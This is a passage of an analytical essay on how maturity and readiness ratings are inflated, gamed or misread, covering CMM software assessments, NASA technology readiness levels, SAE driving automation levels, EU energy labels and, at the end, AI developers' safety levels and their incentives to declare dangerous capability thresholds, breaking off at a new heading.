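Buyers increasingly used the grades anyway. In one contract dispute that the GAO reviewed, officials had compared bidders' processes with the CMM as part of a risk rating that counted as much as cost. By 1998, Defense Department rules required officials to select contractors with a mature software capability, according to *Reuse of Software Capability Evaluations in Source Selection* (1998). Route Fifty's *Feds must weigh worth of vendors' CMM claims* (2002) reported that bidders for major systems such as weapons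 needed "CMM Level 3 equivalence" or had to submit a plan for managing the extra risk.

Bollinger and McGowan (2009) returned to the subject and pointed out that the early evaluations had relied on 85 yes-or-no questions. They called this "astonishingly sparse" for a label that could keep a company out of federal contracts. Even so, they described CMMI as the best available set of minimum requirements for truly important software.

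Private customers went further than the government. Many American companies were moving software work abroad, especially to India, and used levels to narrow long lists of unfamiliar suppliers. Dennis Callahan, chief information officer of the insurer Guardian Life, told Koch that level 5 was now "a condition of getting into the game".

### Koch's investigation

Koch begins with an assessor, under the pseudonym Jane Smith. About ten years earlier, she had visited a company that wanted level 2 to bid for defence contracts. From early discussions, she judged it to be at level 1. An executive asked her and a colleague, "How much for a Level 2?" She walked out, but her colleague stayed, and the company got its rating.

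This is the most damaging story in the article, and readers cannot check it. Most of the other claims come from people who gave their names but rarely named the companies they accused.

| What Koch reports | Who says so | Kind of distortion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A company at level 1 obtained level 2 after an executive asked the price | "Jane Smith", an anonymous assessor who left before any deal | Inflation |
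| Chinese consultancies promised their clients a level and expected the assessor to grant it | Frank Koch, an assessor who shares the journalist's surname | Inflation |
| An assessor lost a licence for improperly awarding level 4 | Will Hayes, who managed quality for the institute's appraisal programme | Inflation |
| A foreign supplier claimed level 4 but had never had an assessment | Ron Radice, an assessor and former institute official | Inflation |
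| Managers told all their developers what to say to the assessor | David Constant, an assessor | Gaming |
| Contractors crammed for the questionnaire of 1987 | Jesse Martak, who ran a development group at Westinghouse | Gaming |
| Companies advertised a rating of some projects as a rating of the whole firm | Koch's own search and interviews | Flattering unit |

The best-documented form of inflation is claiming a level for a whole firm when only part of its work was assessed. Jay Douglass, the institute's director of business development, denied that any company would do this and said companies named the development centre or product group that had earned the level. But Koch searched a news archive and found four companies, Cognizant, Patni, Satyam and Zensar, that claimed "enterprise CMM 5" without explaining where the assessments had taken place or how many projects they covered. All the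 service companies he interviewed also applied their ratings to the whole firm, although assessors had examined only 10 to 30 percent of their projects.

The companies had a reasonable defence. From level 3 upwards, all of an organisation's projects must use a common process, so a sample of projects should represent the rest. This works if the sample is typical and the company stays roughly the same. But some Indian companies were adding 50 to 60 developers a week, and a company could also change its process or buy another firm after the assessment. The samples may not have been typical either. In *Can you trust software capability evaluations?*, O'Connell (2000) had already listed unsuitable sample projects, coached staff and deliberately vague answers among the practices that distorted results.

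Companies also did not have to repeat their assessments, so they could display an old rating for as long as they liked, even though most of the experts Koch consulted thought a rating was out of date after two years. Under ISACA's *CMMI Acquisition Handbook* (2025), a full rating now expires after three years, and a bidder can no longer rely on results from an unrelated division.

Apparently, few customers asked for evidence. V. Srinivisan, managing director of ICICI Infotech, an Indian company that claimed level 5, said that fewer than 10 percent of customers wanted proof. This is one executive's impression of his own customers, though it reflects poorly on them and on the rating. Those who did want to check had to rely on documents from the supplier. The institute received a record of each assessment but would not release information about the companies, and assessors' reports to customers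 had no standard content. An anonymous assessor told Koch that clients made her reduce detailed findings to shallow slides.

Temin, the editorial director of the trade publication *GCN*, compared CMM claims in 2002 with amplifier advertisements from the 1960s. Under some rating systems, a manufacturer could sell a 25-watt amplifier as one with 150 watts of "peak music power". Such claims became more comparable as buyers learned what the numbers meant. Temin thought claims about software would be harder to compare, because nobody can measure a development process on a test bench.

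Some of Koch's evidence is more favourable to the ratings. Constant stopped interviews that managers had coached people for, and chose new people to question at short notice. He found that the company was very good and would easily have reached its level without the coaching. Martak admitted to gaming the assessment under the original questionnaire. He said the 1991 revision made this much harder because trained assessors now checked what companies actually did, and he recalled telling his managers, "If you have a good lead appraiser, you can't fake it out."

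An assessment cost about $100,000, and a company took seven years on average to move from level 1 to level 5, so a shortcut could save a lot of money. Companies could use their own employees as lead assessors. Even an outside lead assessor worked with a team of employees from the company, which wanted a particular result. Humphrey was not surprised by the consequences, and told Koch that someone was going to cheat with a simple number and "lots of money" involved.

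### What the Pentagon found

Koch was writing for a magazine whose readers bought software, and a scandal would interest them more than a sound rating. Defense Department officials reached similar conclusions, although they had less reason to exaggerate because the department had paid for the CMM and continued to sponsor CMMI.

Schaeffer, presenting the department's view as CMMI's sponsor in 2006, reported that programmes worked at lower levels than their companies had achieved and advertised. Companies did not consistently apply higher-level practices to a project once they had won the contract. Richter (2006), of the Institute for Defense Analyses, added in *Resolving CMMI Issues* that assessors' samples did not always cover enough of the organisation, and that people disagreed about what levels 4 and 5 required.

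These findings do not show that most of the ratings were inflated, because an accurate rating could still disappoint a customer who relied on it. A company might have earned level 5 on the projects it showed the assessor, then staffed a new contract with people who had never used its process. For example, Rick Harris, who managed software development at OnStar, a division of General Motors, told Koch that a manager at one of his level 5 suppliers did not know how to write a software test plan and that Harris's staff had to teach him.

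By 2007 the department was trying to make less depend on maturity levels. *CMMI Update for Acquirers* (2007) told officials inviting bids to ask for capability in the processes that mattered most to their programme, rather than for a maturity level. Defense AT&L's *Improving the Integrity of the CMMI Product Suite* (2007) called this lack of emphasis on ratings prudent, since some suppliers did not behave as their levels implied. Humphrey and Curtis had said in 1991 that the institute was already recommending something similar.

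### Bach's critique and Curtis's reply

James Bach, a process specialist at the packaged-software company Borland, predicted part of this trouble in *The Immaturity of CMM* (Bach, 1994). He argued that the model leads companies to pursue a higher level instead of better work. He called this "level envy" and thought the model's structure caused it.

Curtis wrote *A Mature View of the CMM* as a reply, but he conceded much of this point. In the early 1990s he heard executives at respected companies repeat the slogan "Level 5 by 1995!" By the middle of the decade, they were hoping for level 2 or 3. He also described follow-up assessments in which everyone wanted the next level, nobody wanted to find problems, and staff gave canned answers.

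The two men disagreed about the cause. Curtis blamed companies that ignored the institute's advice. He said the institute trained evaluators to compare bidders' strengths and weaknesses instead of scoring their levels. Bach's explanation has held up better. Buyers kept asking for levels despite that advice, presumably because a number from 1 to 5 fits into a contract more easily than a profile of strengths and weaknesses. But the pressure came partly from how customers used the number, which the model's designers could not fully control.

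Another of Bach's warnings seems to have held up. He thought that companies that made their processes official often ended up with an oversimplified public process and a richer private one that staff had to practise "undercover". An assessor would then be rating the public one. Bach offered no data, and the private process he described was better than the official one, whereas the Pentagon later complained of projects that fell short of the official process. But in both cases the documented process didn't match the actual work.

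Bach and Curtis both used IBM's air traffic control project as evidence. A member of a government audit team had told Bach that IBM scored high on maturity, and Bach counted the project's failure against the model. Curtis thought it supported the model, because IBM had bypassed its own processes. They could both be right about the facts, since a company may deserve its level and still abandon its process when a customer sets an impossible deadline. The level is then a poor guide to that project.

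Bach's complaint about evidence also survives, since the institute had case studies but no control group.

Bach's broader attack is less convincing because he generalised from successful companies. He argued that the CMM could destroy a company's ability to innovate, and that successful firms such as Microsoft, Apple and Borland would probably have rated only level 1. Curtis replied that most personal-computer software companies from the early 1980s had since disappeared, and that the survivors were notorious for late and faulty products. He added that the institute had designed the CMM for established organisations whose customers expected reliable products on time, not start-ups. However, Curtis could not show that the CMM would have saved the companies that disappeared.

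Bach also claimed that the model ignored people and did not allow companies to skip levels. Curtis answered that it was mainly about how talented people work together, and that nothing in it stopped a company from adopting a higher-level practice early. Bach had admitted that he hadn't reviewed the long document detailing the model's practices, so Curtis is the more reliable guide to what the model required.

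In a 1999 postscript, Bach accepted that the CMM was useful as a list of issues worth addressing. Curtis had described it as a set of guidelines for deciding what to improve first, so the two nearly agreed about its contents. They still disagreed about the levels, which are still in use. Bach wrote in 2019 that almost none of his clients mentioned the CMM any more, but the CMMI Institute counts more than 19,000 approved appraisals between 2019 and 2024.

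### Technology readiness levels

People who assign TRLs also have a reason to inflate them. A NASA project needs its new technology at TRL 6 by the preliminary design review, and the engineers who know the technology best often want it to fly. Beauchamp and Frerking encourage outside reviews but say a project at a low TRL may assess itself.

Beauchamp and Frerking also report the problems that led NASA to write its guide: technologists overestimated readiness, flight projects were too averse to risk, proposal review boards differed from one competition to the next, and NASA's centres differed from one another. The first two errors fit each group's interests. A technologist wants a mission to adopt the technology, while a flight project takes the blame if the technology fails. But the definitions were also unclear, so people with no stake could have assigned different levels to the same technology.

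The GAO had criticised NASA for subjectivity in deciding which technologies were critical, as well as in rating them, and warned that this understated the risks of major projects. The choice of technologies matters because NASA gives TRLs only to new technology. A new design counts as "standard engineering", and needs no TRL, if similar designs have already worked in space-like conditions or if well-validated analysis supports it. In the earlier example of a landing system, the radar held the whole system down to level 3. If the project could persuade reviewers that the radar was standard engineering, it could raise the system's level by leaving the radar out, without inflating the rating of any part.

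GAO's 2020 guide says that many programmes ran late and over budget because of overly optimistic assumptions about maturing a technology. Those assumptions can be wrong even when the maturity rating is accurate. For example, a manager may correctly report TRL 4 but be unrealistic in expecting to reach TRL 7 within a year. Cost overruns alone therefore can't show whether a programme inflated its rating or underestimated the work left to do.

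Cases in which a reviewer lowered a stated TRL, with both numbers on record, are hard to find. The closest example is terrain-relative navigation, which was rated TRL 7 after test landings on Earth, although a strict reading of the level would have kept it at TRL 6. Beauchamp and Frerking chose the example to illustrate the scale, long after the Mars landing had succeeded, and had no obvious reason to exaggerate. Generous interpretation can evidently raise ratings even when no money depends on them.

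Weapons programmes are evidence against this. Most of those in the GAO's 2007 review had started with immature technologies according to the department's own data, so programme offices must often have been willing to report low levels. One likely reason is that the department usually let them proceed anyway, so they had little to gain by hiding the problem. If so, enforcing a gate more strictly stops more of the programmes that report honestly and gives the others a stronger reason to report a higher level.

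### How much inflation anyone has measured

Nobody in this debate reports what share of ratings were too high. Only a few cases compare the level claimed or awarded with the level that was justified. Radice's supplier claimed level 4 without an assessment, and Smith's company obtained level 2 when she thought it was at level 1. Terrain-relative navigation received TRL 7, where a strict reading gives TRL 6. In another case, Hayes confirmed that an assessor had improperly awarded level 4, but Koch does not report the correct level.

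The institute's disciplinary record is weak evidence of how often ratings were inflated. In 2004 it had authorised about 220 people to lead CMM assessments, and Hayes would acknowledge only one recent case of a revoked licence. But the institute did not monitor what companies claimed, and experienced assessors said it had rarely punished anyone in the early years, so there could have been far more bad ratings than the one revocation suggests.

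Reasoning, a company that inspects code automatically, examined 89 applications and relied on the companies that developed them to report their own CMM levels. Applications from companies that reported a level had about as many defects as the rest, and those from companies that reported level 5 had the most on average. One would expect this if many of the levels were false, but it does not prove that they were. The CMM rates an organisation's process, so a company might honestly be at level 5 and still write poor code. When developers got their code back for repairs, the code from companies that reported a level improved and the rest did not, which suggests that at least some of the levels meant something.

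Measuring inflation properly would require new assessors to re-rate a random sample of companies without knowing their original ratings. The Defense Department's reviews of 2005 and 2006 confirmed that problems existed and produced recommendations, but Schaeffer and Richter list the problems without giving counts.

The missing rate matters because even a little cheating can make the highest levels unreliable. Suppose that 1,000 suppliers compete for work, 300 of them are really at level 3 or above, and 10 are really at level 5. Suppose also that 2 percent of the suppliers below each of these levels falsely claim to have reached it. A customer looking for level 3 would find 314 suppliers, 14 of whom (less than 5 percent) were lying, while a customer looking for level 5 would find about 30, 20 of whom were lying. The numbers are invented, but the customers in Koch's article who insisted on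 level 5 were relying on the level that false claims make least reliable.

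## The case that levels hide too much and are misread

Honest ratings can mislead too. Héder reports that in 2008 a chief scientist at Boeing reviewed the company's research and concluded that most projects had reached TRL 6 before Boeing had committed even 10 percent of the total funds. Someone who knew only that a project was at level 6 of 9 could easily suppose that it was two-thirds finished. The rating would be correct, but the levels show only the order of the stages, not how far apart they are.

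### Arithmetic with levels

Suppose a spacecraft needs a camera and a radio, both at TRL 9, and a new engine at TRL 4. The average is about 7.3, which is above TRL 7, the level the GAO wants before a weapons programme starts system development. But the spacecraft can't fly, because the engine's components have only worked together in a laboratory.

The average also depends on the arbitrary numbers given to the levels. A second spacecraft with all three parts at TRL 7 averages 7, so it looks slightly less mature than the first. Renumbering only levels 1 to 4, as 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, keeps all the levels in the same order, which is all that an ordinal scale records. But it lowers the first spacecraft's average to 6.7 while the second's stays at 7, so the second now looks more mature, although neither spacecraft has changed.

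Methods that use only the order of the levels still work if the levels are renumbered, but they can mislead. The median, or middle rating, of the first spacecraft's parts is 9, which is even more misleading than the average. NASA's weakest-link rule takes the lowest rating, 4, which is the right warning. However, a spacecraft with all three parts at TRL 4 would also get a 4, though it would need much more work.

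Some engineers have tried to calculate a better measure of readiness for whole systems. Brian Sauser and his colleagues proposed a "system readiness level" in 2006, prompted by the loss of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter. The mission failed because some components worked in metric units and others in imperial ones, even though the technologies were individually mature. Sauser's method rates each interface between two parts on a separate nine-level scale, then combines these ratings with the parts' TRLs.

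The method identifies a real gap, but it multiplies ratings, so a part at TRL 3 with an interface at level 6 contributes as much as a part at TRL 6 with an interface at level 3. There is no reason to think the two are equally ready. John Deere, which makes farm machinery, tried the method on one project and gave up. Its engineers told Olechowski and colleagues, "We started working on the math and it didn't work."

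### What engineers find missing

That remark comes from interviews with 19 people at seven organisations: NASA, the defence contractor Raytheon, the oil company BP, the aircraft maker Bombardier, John Deere, the power-equipment maker Alstom and Google's hardware developers. Olechowski and colleagues sorted every problem the interviewees raised with TRLs into 15 challenges. Seven concerned complex systems, six concerned planning and reviews, and two concerned whether the ratings were valid.

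A level doesn't show how hard the next one will be to reach. An engineering manager at BP gave the example of a blowout preventer, the equipment that seals an oil well in an emergency. If it needs new outlet valves that nobody has tested under the sea, the valves are at TRL 3, and the weakest-link rule gives the whole blowout preventer the same rating. "Management gets a minor stroke," he said. But engineers could quickly bring the valves to TRL 5 by testing them in a pressure chamber, while another part rated TRL 3 might need years of research.

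BP dealt with this on one project by giving managers a chart that showed the difficulty (low, medium or high) as well as the level of more than 500 components. Mankins had proposed a separate difficulty scale in 2002, based on how many different approaches a programme would probably have to try, but few organisations adopted it.

Levels also leave out how well parts work together. A technology manager at BP with 18 years in the industry blamed many of the big mistakes he had seen on poor management of interfaces. A consultant said assessors in the oil industry typically rate each component separately, and that two pieces of equipment often don't fit together at first. An Alstom engineer would not call a technology ready "unless it integrates with what's around it", but his company had found no way to write this into its procedures.

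Even NASA has trouble applying the test environment requirement. Under the agency's handbook, a unit that has flown is at TRL 9 only if the new mission uses it in the same configuration and the same environment. In a different configuration, it falls to TRL 5. The guidance implies that a proven vehicle with one new part also falls, but NASA staff told the interviewers that they were still considering the question. At Bombardier, one reviewer would ask for a physical test while another, who had read the same definition, thought a simulation was enough.

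The list of challenges came from only 19 interviews, seven of them from the oil industry, so it could not show which challenges mattered most to TRL users in general. To find out, Tomaschek, Olechowski and colleagues (2016) sent a survey to about 5,370 members of an international society of systems engineers and advertised it in online discussion groups. *A Survey of Technology Readiness Level Users* reports 190 responses, of which 167 were usable and 113 were complete enough to rank the challenges.

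Each person saw 15 sets of five challenges and chose the most and least critical in each set. Every challenge appeared five times, so its score from one person could range from −5 (always least critical) to +5 (always most critical).

| Challenge | Mean score |
| --- | --- |
| Integrating parts into a system | 1.83 |
| Maturity of the interfaces between parts | 1.47 |
| Changes to a proven system or its environment | 1.30 |
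| Rating the system as a whole | 0.88 |
| Likelihood of reaching the next level | 0.35 |
| Imprecise definitions | 0.35 |
| Effort needed to reach the next level | 0.26 |
| Choosing which parts to assess | 0.24 |
| Subjective ratings | 0.15 |
| Matching levels to a project's gates | −0.23 |
| Waivers for technologies that miss a gate | −0.81 |
| Deciding how to act on the ratings | −0.82 |
| Back-up plans | −0.84 |
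| Planning future products | −1.47 |
| Displaying the ratings | −2.67 |

The top four all concern the system rather than any one part, and they stayed the top four in every grouping of respondents that Tomaschek and colleagues tried. The middle scores are too close to rank, but subjectivity, which includes the bias of people who rate their own work, scored well below integration. These users seem to worry more about what an honest TRL rating leaves out than about dishonest ratings.

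The survey may overstate this. Systems engineers are responsible for making parts work together, so they would probably rank integration near the top whatever the scale's other faults. People who rate their own projects may also be reluctant to name bias as the main problem. The method only ranks challenges against each other, so it can't show whether the top one does much damage.

### How definitions lost precision

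Engineers at NASA or Boeing can fill some of these gaps from experience and their employers' handbooks. Héder's main complaint is that the levels spread to new fields without that support.

NASA used the levels as part of a detailed plan. In its 1991 technology programme, basic projects covered TRL 1 to 5 and more focused ones deliberately overlapped them, covering TRL 2 to 7. NASA generally did not hand a technology to a flight programme until it reached TRL 7. The agency also expected many technologies to fail. Each year it ended enough basic projects to free 15 to 20 percent of their budget for new ones.

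The European Union adopted the levels without most of these arrangements. Its research programme often paid for work between two levels, such as 5 and 7, with no plan for who would take over afterwards. The expert group that recommended TRLs in 2011 wrote that the return on investment in the demonstration stage was "de-facto guaranteed". Héder calculates how unlikely this was. If 10 percent of technologies dropped out at each of the eight steps from TRL 1 to TRL 9, only 43 percent would reach the top, and a dropout rate of 20 percent would leave 17 percent.

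The EU also seemed to budget as if the steps were roughly equal. Under one scheme, it planned to give projects €1 million to €2 million to go from about TRL 6 to TRL 9. Projects going from TRL 4 to 6 received similar amounts, although Héder estimates that the later steps cost at least ten times as much.

The wording changed as well. The table compares versions of level 7, which was the top of NASA's original scale.

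| Version | What level 7 requires |
| --- | --- |
| NASA, 1989 | "System adequacy validated in space" |
| NASA, 1995 | "System prototype demonstration in a space environment" |
| NASA, later draft | A prototype demonstration in "an operational environment", on the ground, in the air or in space, with documented results that agree with predictions |
| US Defense Department | A prototype demonstration in an operational environment, for example in an aircraft, in a vehicle or in space |
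| EU, 2014 | "System prototype demonstration in operational environment" |

NASA itself replaced "space" with "operational" in a draft that appears in the National Academies' *Definitions for Technology Readiness Levels*. The draft is also rather confusing, because it says that engineers should operate the prototype in a "relevant environment" to demonstrate its performance in the "actual operational environment". This wording makes it easier to defend the TRL 7 that terrain-relative navigation received for landings on Earth.

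The EU's one-line definition is almost the same as NASA's and the Defense Department's, but NASA and the department also explain each level and specify the evidence it requires. The EU provided no such guidance outside a few fields, mainly space and weapons, where others had already written it. An applicant with a new teaching method or a hospital scheduling system has to decide what an "operational environment" is, and the official who reads the application may decide differently.

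Space also has the advantage of staying the same. Héder contrasts it with computer security, using the example of SHA-1, which produces a short fingerprint of a file so that people can detect tampering. SHA-1 was reliable enough for TRL 9 when it came out in the 1990s. By 2015, someone with about $100,000 could rent enough computing power to forge a fingerprint. SHA-1 itself had not changed, and the scale has no level for a proven technology that has stopped being safe. He therefore thinks a rating in information technology means little unless it specifies an environment and a date.

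Héder also objects that the EU equates completing all nine levels with going from "idea to market", although a technology can work perfectly and still have no buyers. Australia's renewable energy agency uses a separate six-level scale for commercial readiness for this reason.

Héder predicted that the levels would become a source of confusion and abuse in EU funding. He based this on policy documents, and hardly any of the affected projects had finished when he wrote, so he could not show that it had happened. He also thought that a shared vocabulary could be valuable in Europe, with its many languages and engineering traditions, provided each field wrote its own guidelines.

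### Drivers and the levels of driving automation

The public usually sees a level without any guidelines. SAE International, an engineering society, divides driving automation into six levels by how a person and a car share the work. At Level 0, the person does all the driving. At Level 1, the car helps with either steering or speed, and at Level 2 with both, while the driver watches the road. At Level 3, the car drives itself in some conditions, but the driver must take over when alerted. At Level 4, nobody needs to take over while the car stays within its limits, and at Level 5 it has no such limits.

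The steps between levels aren't equally important to a driver, although they look equal. Level 2 adds a convenience to Level 1, but at Level 3 the driver no longer has to watch the road. A driver who stops watching at Level 2 could cause a crash.

*Consumer Confusion with Levels of Vehicle Automation*, by Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues (July 2018), tested how well people understood these responsibilities. Of the 292 experienced drivers recruited online, 111 saw SAE's terms and definitions, and the other 181 saw simpler ones the researchers had written, such as "Supervised Driving". After reading each level's definition, the drivers ticked which of four tasks they would still perform: braking and accelerating, steering, monitoring the surroundings, and responding in an emergency.

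These drivers averaged 2.77 out of 4 with the definition in front of them, only moderately better than the 2 they would have averaged by ticking boxes at random. They did best near the ends of the scale, where either the person or the car does nearly everything. The simpler terms raised scores at two levels, lowered them at two and made no clear difference at the other two. The researchers suggested telling consumers only whether they are "driving" or "riding".

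These results probably exaggerate the confusion somewhat. The drivers' average age was over 60, and some answers marked as wrong were reasonable. The lowest scores, below 2, were for a car that drives itself only in certain conditions, such as on highways. The researchers expected people to tick nothing, but the owner would have to steer the car everywhere else.

Experts also have trouble with the levels. J.D. Power, a consortium at MIT and a consumer education group surveyed drivers on what "self-driving" meant. The Streetsblog San Francisco opinion piece *We're Using the Wrong Tools to Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation* (2021) argued that the survey's designers had misused SAE's terms. According to the piece, a correct question would have asked about "either high or full driving automation features", which most drivers would not have understood. It adds that even SAE's chart oversimplifies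 Level 3. If the piece is right, the public can't follow the scale's precise terms, and SAE's simplified chart is inaccurate.

Other surveys suggest that misunderstanding is common, partly because of brand names. The American motoring association AAA found that 22 percent of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot or ProPILOT to drive without supervision, according to Robotics & Automation News (2023). Nearly one in ten drivers thought they could buy a car that would drive while they slept. These people may never have heard of SAE's levels, so the findings are better evidence that the public needs a clear label than that SAE's levels are flawed.

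Experience with a system doesn't necessarily correct false beliefs about it. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* describes a study in which 90 drivers received brief training on a real Level 2 system, presented under an invented name, and then drove the car. Many differences in the drivers' understanding remained after the drive, and some had grown.

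### The crowded top of the energy label

Shoppers face a similar problem with the EU's energy label, which rates appliances by how efficiently they use electricity. Starting in 1995, its classes ran from A, the best, to G. Manufacturers improved their products until an A rating no longer distinguished the best ones, so the EU added A+, A++ and A+++. From 2014, shops could no longer take new refrigerators rated below A+. A shopper who saw A+ on a refrigerator might reasonably have thought it was one of the best, even though it was in the lowest class still allowed.

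People interviewed soon after the classes A+, A++ and A+++ appeared on the EU's redesigned energy label found A+++ less motivating than a plain A had been, according to CLASP's *European Union Re-scales Energy Label*. In March 2021 the EU returned to an A to G scale for refrigerators and several other products, and at first left A empty to make room for better models.

Faure, Guetlein and Schleich (2021), in *Effects of rescaling the EU energy label on household preferences*, tested the change in advance on 1,099 German households. Participants imagined that their refrigerator had broken down and made six choices, each between two replacements that differed in size, price, warranty, customer rating and energy class. One group saw the old label, with classes A+, A++ and A+++. Another saw the new label, on which those classes became G, E and B. A third saw both.

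People would pay about €331 more for a refrigerator in the top class than for one in the bottom class with the old label, and €564 more with the new one. Those who saw both labels behaved like those who saw only the old one. Faure and colleagues estimated that the new label alone would raise the top class's share of sales from 37 to 53 percent.

People evidently saw the five steps from G to B as a bigger improvement than the two steps from A+ to A+++, although both stood for the same improvement in the experiment. The new label also coloured the three classes red, yellow and green, whereas all three had been green before, so the letters may not explain the whole effect. Either way, the number and colour of the classes changed how much people valued efficiency.

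Real shoppers responded much less. Doganoglu, Grzybowski and Verboven (2025), in *How Effective are Energy Labels?*, used refrigerator sales in Belgium, France, Germany and Poland from 2019 to 2022 to estimate how buyers weighed price against electricity costs. They then simulated the new labels on the products on sale just before the change. In the simulation, the average energy use of refrigerators sold fell by only 0.7 percent in France and 2.2 percent in Germany, with the other two countries in between. Buyers gave too little weight to electricity costs under both labels, though the problem was smaller under the new one.

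Doganoglu and colleagues also simulated a ban on classes F and G, with class E models taking their place. The ban cut energy use by 9.6 to 15.5 percent but raised prices by 6.4 to 9.4 percent. Because the ban uses the same letters as the label, the simulations suggest that a level can be much more effective when a regulator uses it to refuse a product than when it only informs the public.

The scale did not hide the details here, since both labels also gave the appliance's electricity consumption in kilowatt-hours. Many shoppers presumably relied on the letter because it was easier, so printing more facts beside a level may not prevent misreading.

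The EU rescales the label again when the top classes fill up, as ANEC and BEUC's *The New Energy Label* (2017) explains. This keeps the letters useful for comparing current products but makes it harder to compare them with older ones. A refrigerator rated A+++ in February 2021 could be anything from B to F a month later, so an energy class, like a computer security rating, needs to be given with its date.

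### Arguments instead of levels

One response to these objections is to ask for a written argument instead of a level. Of the AI companies described here, Anthropic has moved furthest in this direction. Earlier versions of its policy attached a list of required controls to each ASL. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls such lists "overly rigid" for future levels of capability and describes what a developer should be able to show.

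For example, one of its thresholds concerns models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. The policy says a developer with such a model should make "a strong argument" that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, whether they use the developer's products or steal the model. It suggests what this argument will probably require, but the developer may make it in another way.

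A company could have every control on a list and still be unsafe if the controls left a gap between them, much as the Mars Climate Orbiter failed even though its parts were mature. A company arguing that it is safe has to consider the controls together. It can also discuss whether a test resembled real use, which matters for AI models because their test results are often ambiguous.

Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, in which it argues in prose how large its models' risks are. Each report must cover the threats the company considered, the evidence about its models' abilities and behaviour, and the safeguards in place, then estimate the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. Readers can therefore see how a dangerous ability and the safeguards against it fit together, which they can't see from separate ratings of the two.

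The policy still uses levels. Capability thresholds determine when a stronger argument is necessary, although Anthropic observed in 2025 that these thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". The policy also describes the security that the most dangerous models will need by referring to level 4 on RAND's scale of security levels.

The main objection to prose is that it is harder to compare and enforce than levels. Congress could act on the GAO's reports partly because anyone can count how many weapons programmes started below the required TRL, whereas weak arguments can't be counted. Companies already define their tiers differently, but a reader can put two definitions side by side. Two long risk reports are harder to compare because they may consider different threats and rely on different tests, even if both conclude that the risk is low.

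An argument is also a weaker check on release than a list of requirements. A list is set before anyone knows how expensive it will be to meet. A company usually writes its argument when the model exists and staff want to release it, and the word "strong" leaves a lot of room for judgement. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. The same rewrite of the policy dropped the company's earlier commitment to pause, so less now depends on their decision. By contrast, the Software Engineering Institute reduced the room for judgement in the CMM in 1993, when it removed words like "effective" from the model's goals.

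The policy concedes part of this objection, saying that flexibility "creates a challenge" because developers may disagree widely about what good risk assessment looks like. Its preferred solution is for third parties to decide which developers must provide arguments and whether those arguments are good enough, and for countries to agree on common standards of evidence. Anthropic also hopes that its recommendations will become "increasingly specific over time", which could make them more like the lists they replaced.

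A written argument seems most useful to a regulator or customer with the time and expertise to examine it and the power to reject it. NASA's reviewers are in a similar position when they ask for evidence behind every TRL. Few drivers or refrigerator buyers would read a written argument, and many legislators wouldn't either, so someone would still have to give them a short answer.

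## Do AI companies declare a dangerous level when it costs them?

Some suppliers claimed more maturity than they had because a high level could win them a contract. Declaring a model dangerous costs an AI company money, so if AI companies respond to financial incentives as those suppliers did, they are likely to understate what their models can do and overstate how strong their safeguards are.

Anthropic and OpenAI have had to decide whether to declare a level several times since May 2025. Their decisions only partly answer the question, because if a company crossed a threshold and kept quiet, the public wouldn't know unless someone exposed it.

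### When silence is cheaper

Suppose a lab thinks there is a chance p that its newest model has crossed a capability threshold. Declaring this costs the lab C, mainly in delays and lost sales. Staying silent costs the lab only if the model has crossed the threshold and somebody finds out. If the chance of exposure is then q, and exposure would cost the lab L in lawsuits, lost customers and lost staff, silence costs p × q × L on average. A lab that cares only about its own costs declares when p × q × L is greater than C.

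As an invented example, if q is 0.3 and L is $500 million, staying silent costs the lab $150 million on average when it is certain that its model has crossed the line, and proportionately less when it is unsure. If declaring costs $100 million, the lab declares only when p is above about 0.67 (100/150), but if declaring costs $30 million, it declares whenever p is above 0.2 (30/150).

| Cost of declaring (C) | The lab declares only if p is above |
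| --- | --- |
| 15 | 0.1 |
| 30 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.67 |
| 150 or more | It never declares |

In the bottom row, the lab keeps quiet even if it is certain that it has reached the threshold. A company that ties a threshold to a very expensive response, such as a long pause, may therefore never announce that it has reached that threshold.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy told the company to treat doubtful cases as crossings, so it might have had to declare a crossing when p was only 0.1. With these numbers, a self-interested lab would follow that rule only if declaring cost less than 15.

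The lab also has some control over the numbers. Its estimate of p comes largely from its own tests, so it can keep that estimate low by not testing very hard. It can lower C by deciding that the safeguards it already has are the ones the threshold requires.

Other motives could make a lab declare earlier than this model predicts. A lab that cares about the people its model might harm counts an undeclared crossing as a further loss, whether or not anyone finds out. If it values that loss at 300, the expected loss from silence is p × (150 + 300), and with C at 100 the lab declares once p exceeds 0.22 instead of 0.67. A lab that is about to sell shares could face lawsuits from investors if it hides something, which raises L. A lab that attracts customers by calling its model dangerously capable can subtract the value of that publicity from C.

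### Anthropic's first ASL-3 model

Under its policy in force in April 2025, Anthropic could release a new model only if the model was far enough below the capability thresholds or the company had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place. In Anthropic's own tests, Claude Opus 4 was better than earlier models at advising novices on biological weapons. The company had not determined that the model needed the ASL-3 safeguards, but it couldn't clearly rule this out, so it activated them as a precaution and released the model in May.

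Anthropic seems to have acted when p was fairly low. Karnofsky explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company felt it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

The decision fits the incentive model, since declaring put a fairly light burden on Anthropic. The protections took a lot of work and blocked some harmless requests, but they did not keep the model off the market. A lab in that position should declare early even if it considers only its own interests, so the case is weak evidence of whether Anthropic would have accepted a long delay.

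Anthropic had also just made the safeguard requirements easier to meet. Version 2.2 of the policy, which took effect on May 14 according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), no longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders. The company activated ASL-3 days later. Karnofsky's personal view, which is plausible, is that Anthropic made the change because stopping skilled employees with authorised access to the model weights would have been unrealistic in the time available.

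The change is also a reason to worry, because Anthropic made it when it had the most to gain from it. If a company lowers a standard because it can't meet it in time, the standard no longer constrains the company's decision to release a model. Under the earlier wording, Anthropic might have had to delay the model or argue that temporary measures were enough, which the policy allowed when the company could not put the full safeguards in place immediately. The change may still have been sensible. Staff had disagreed about whether the old standard covered such insiders at all. The immediate danger was also that a novice would get help from the model, and most novices would find it easier to try a jailbreak than to recruit an Anthropic engineer.

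### Pressure at the next thresholds

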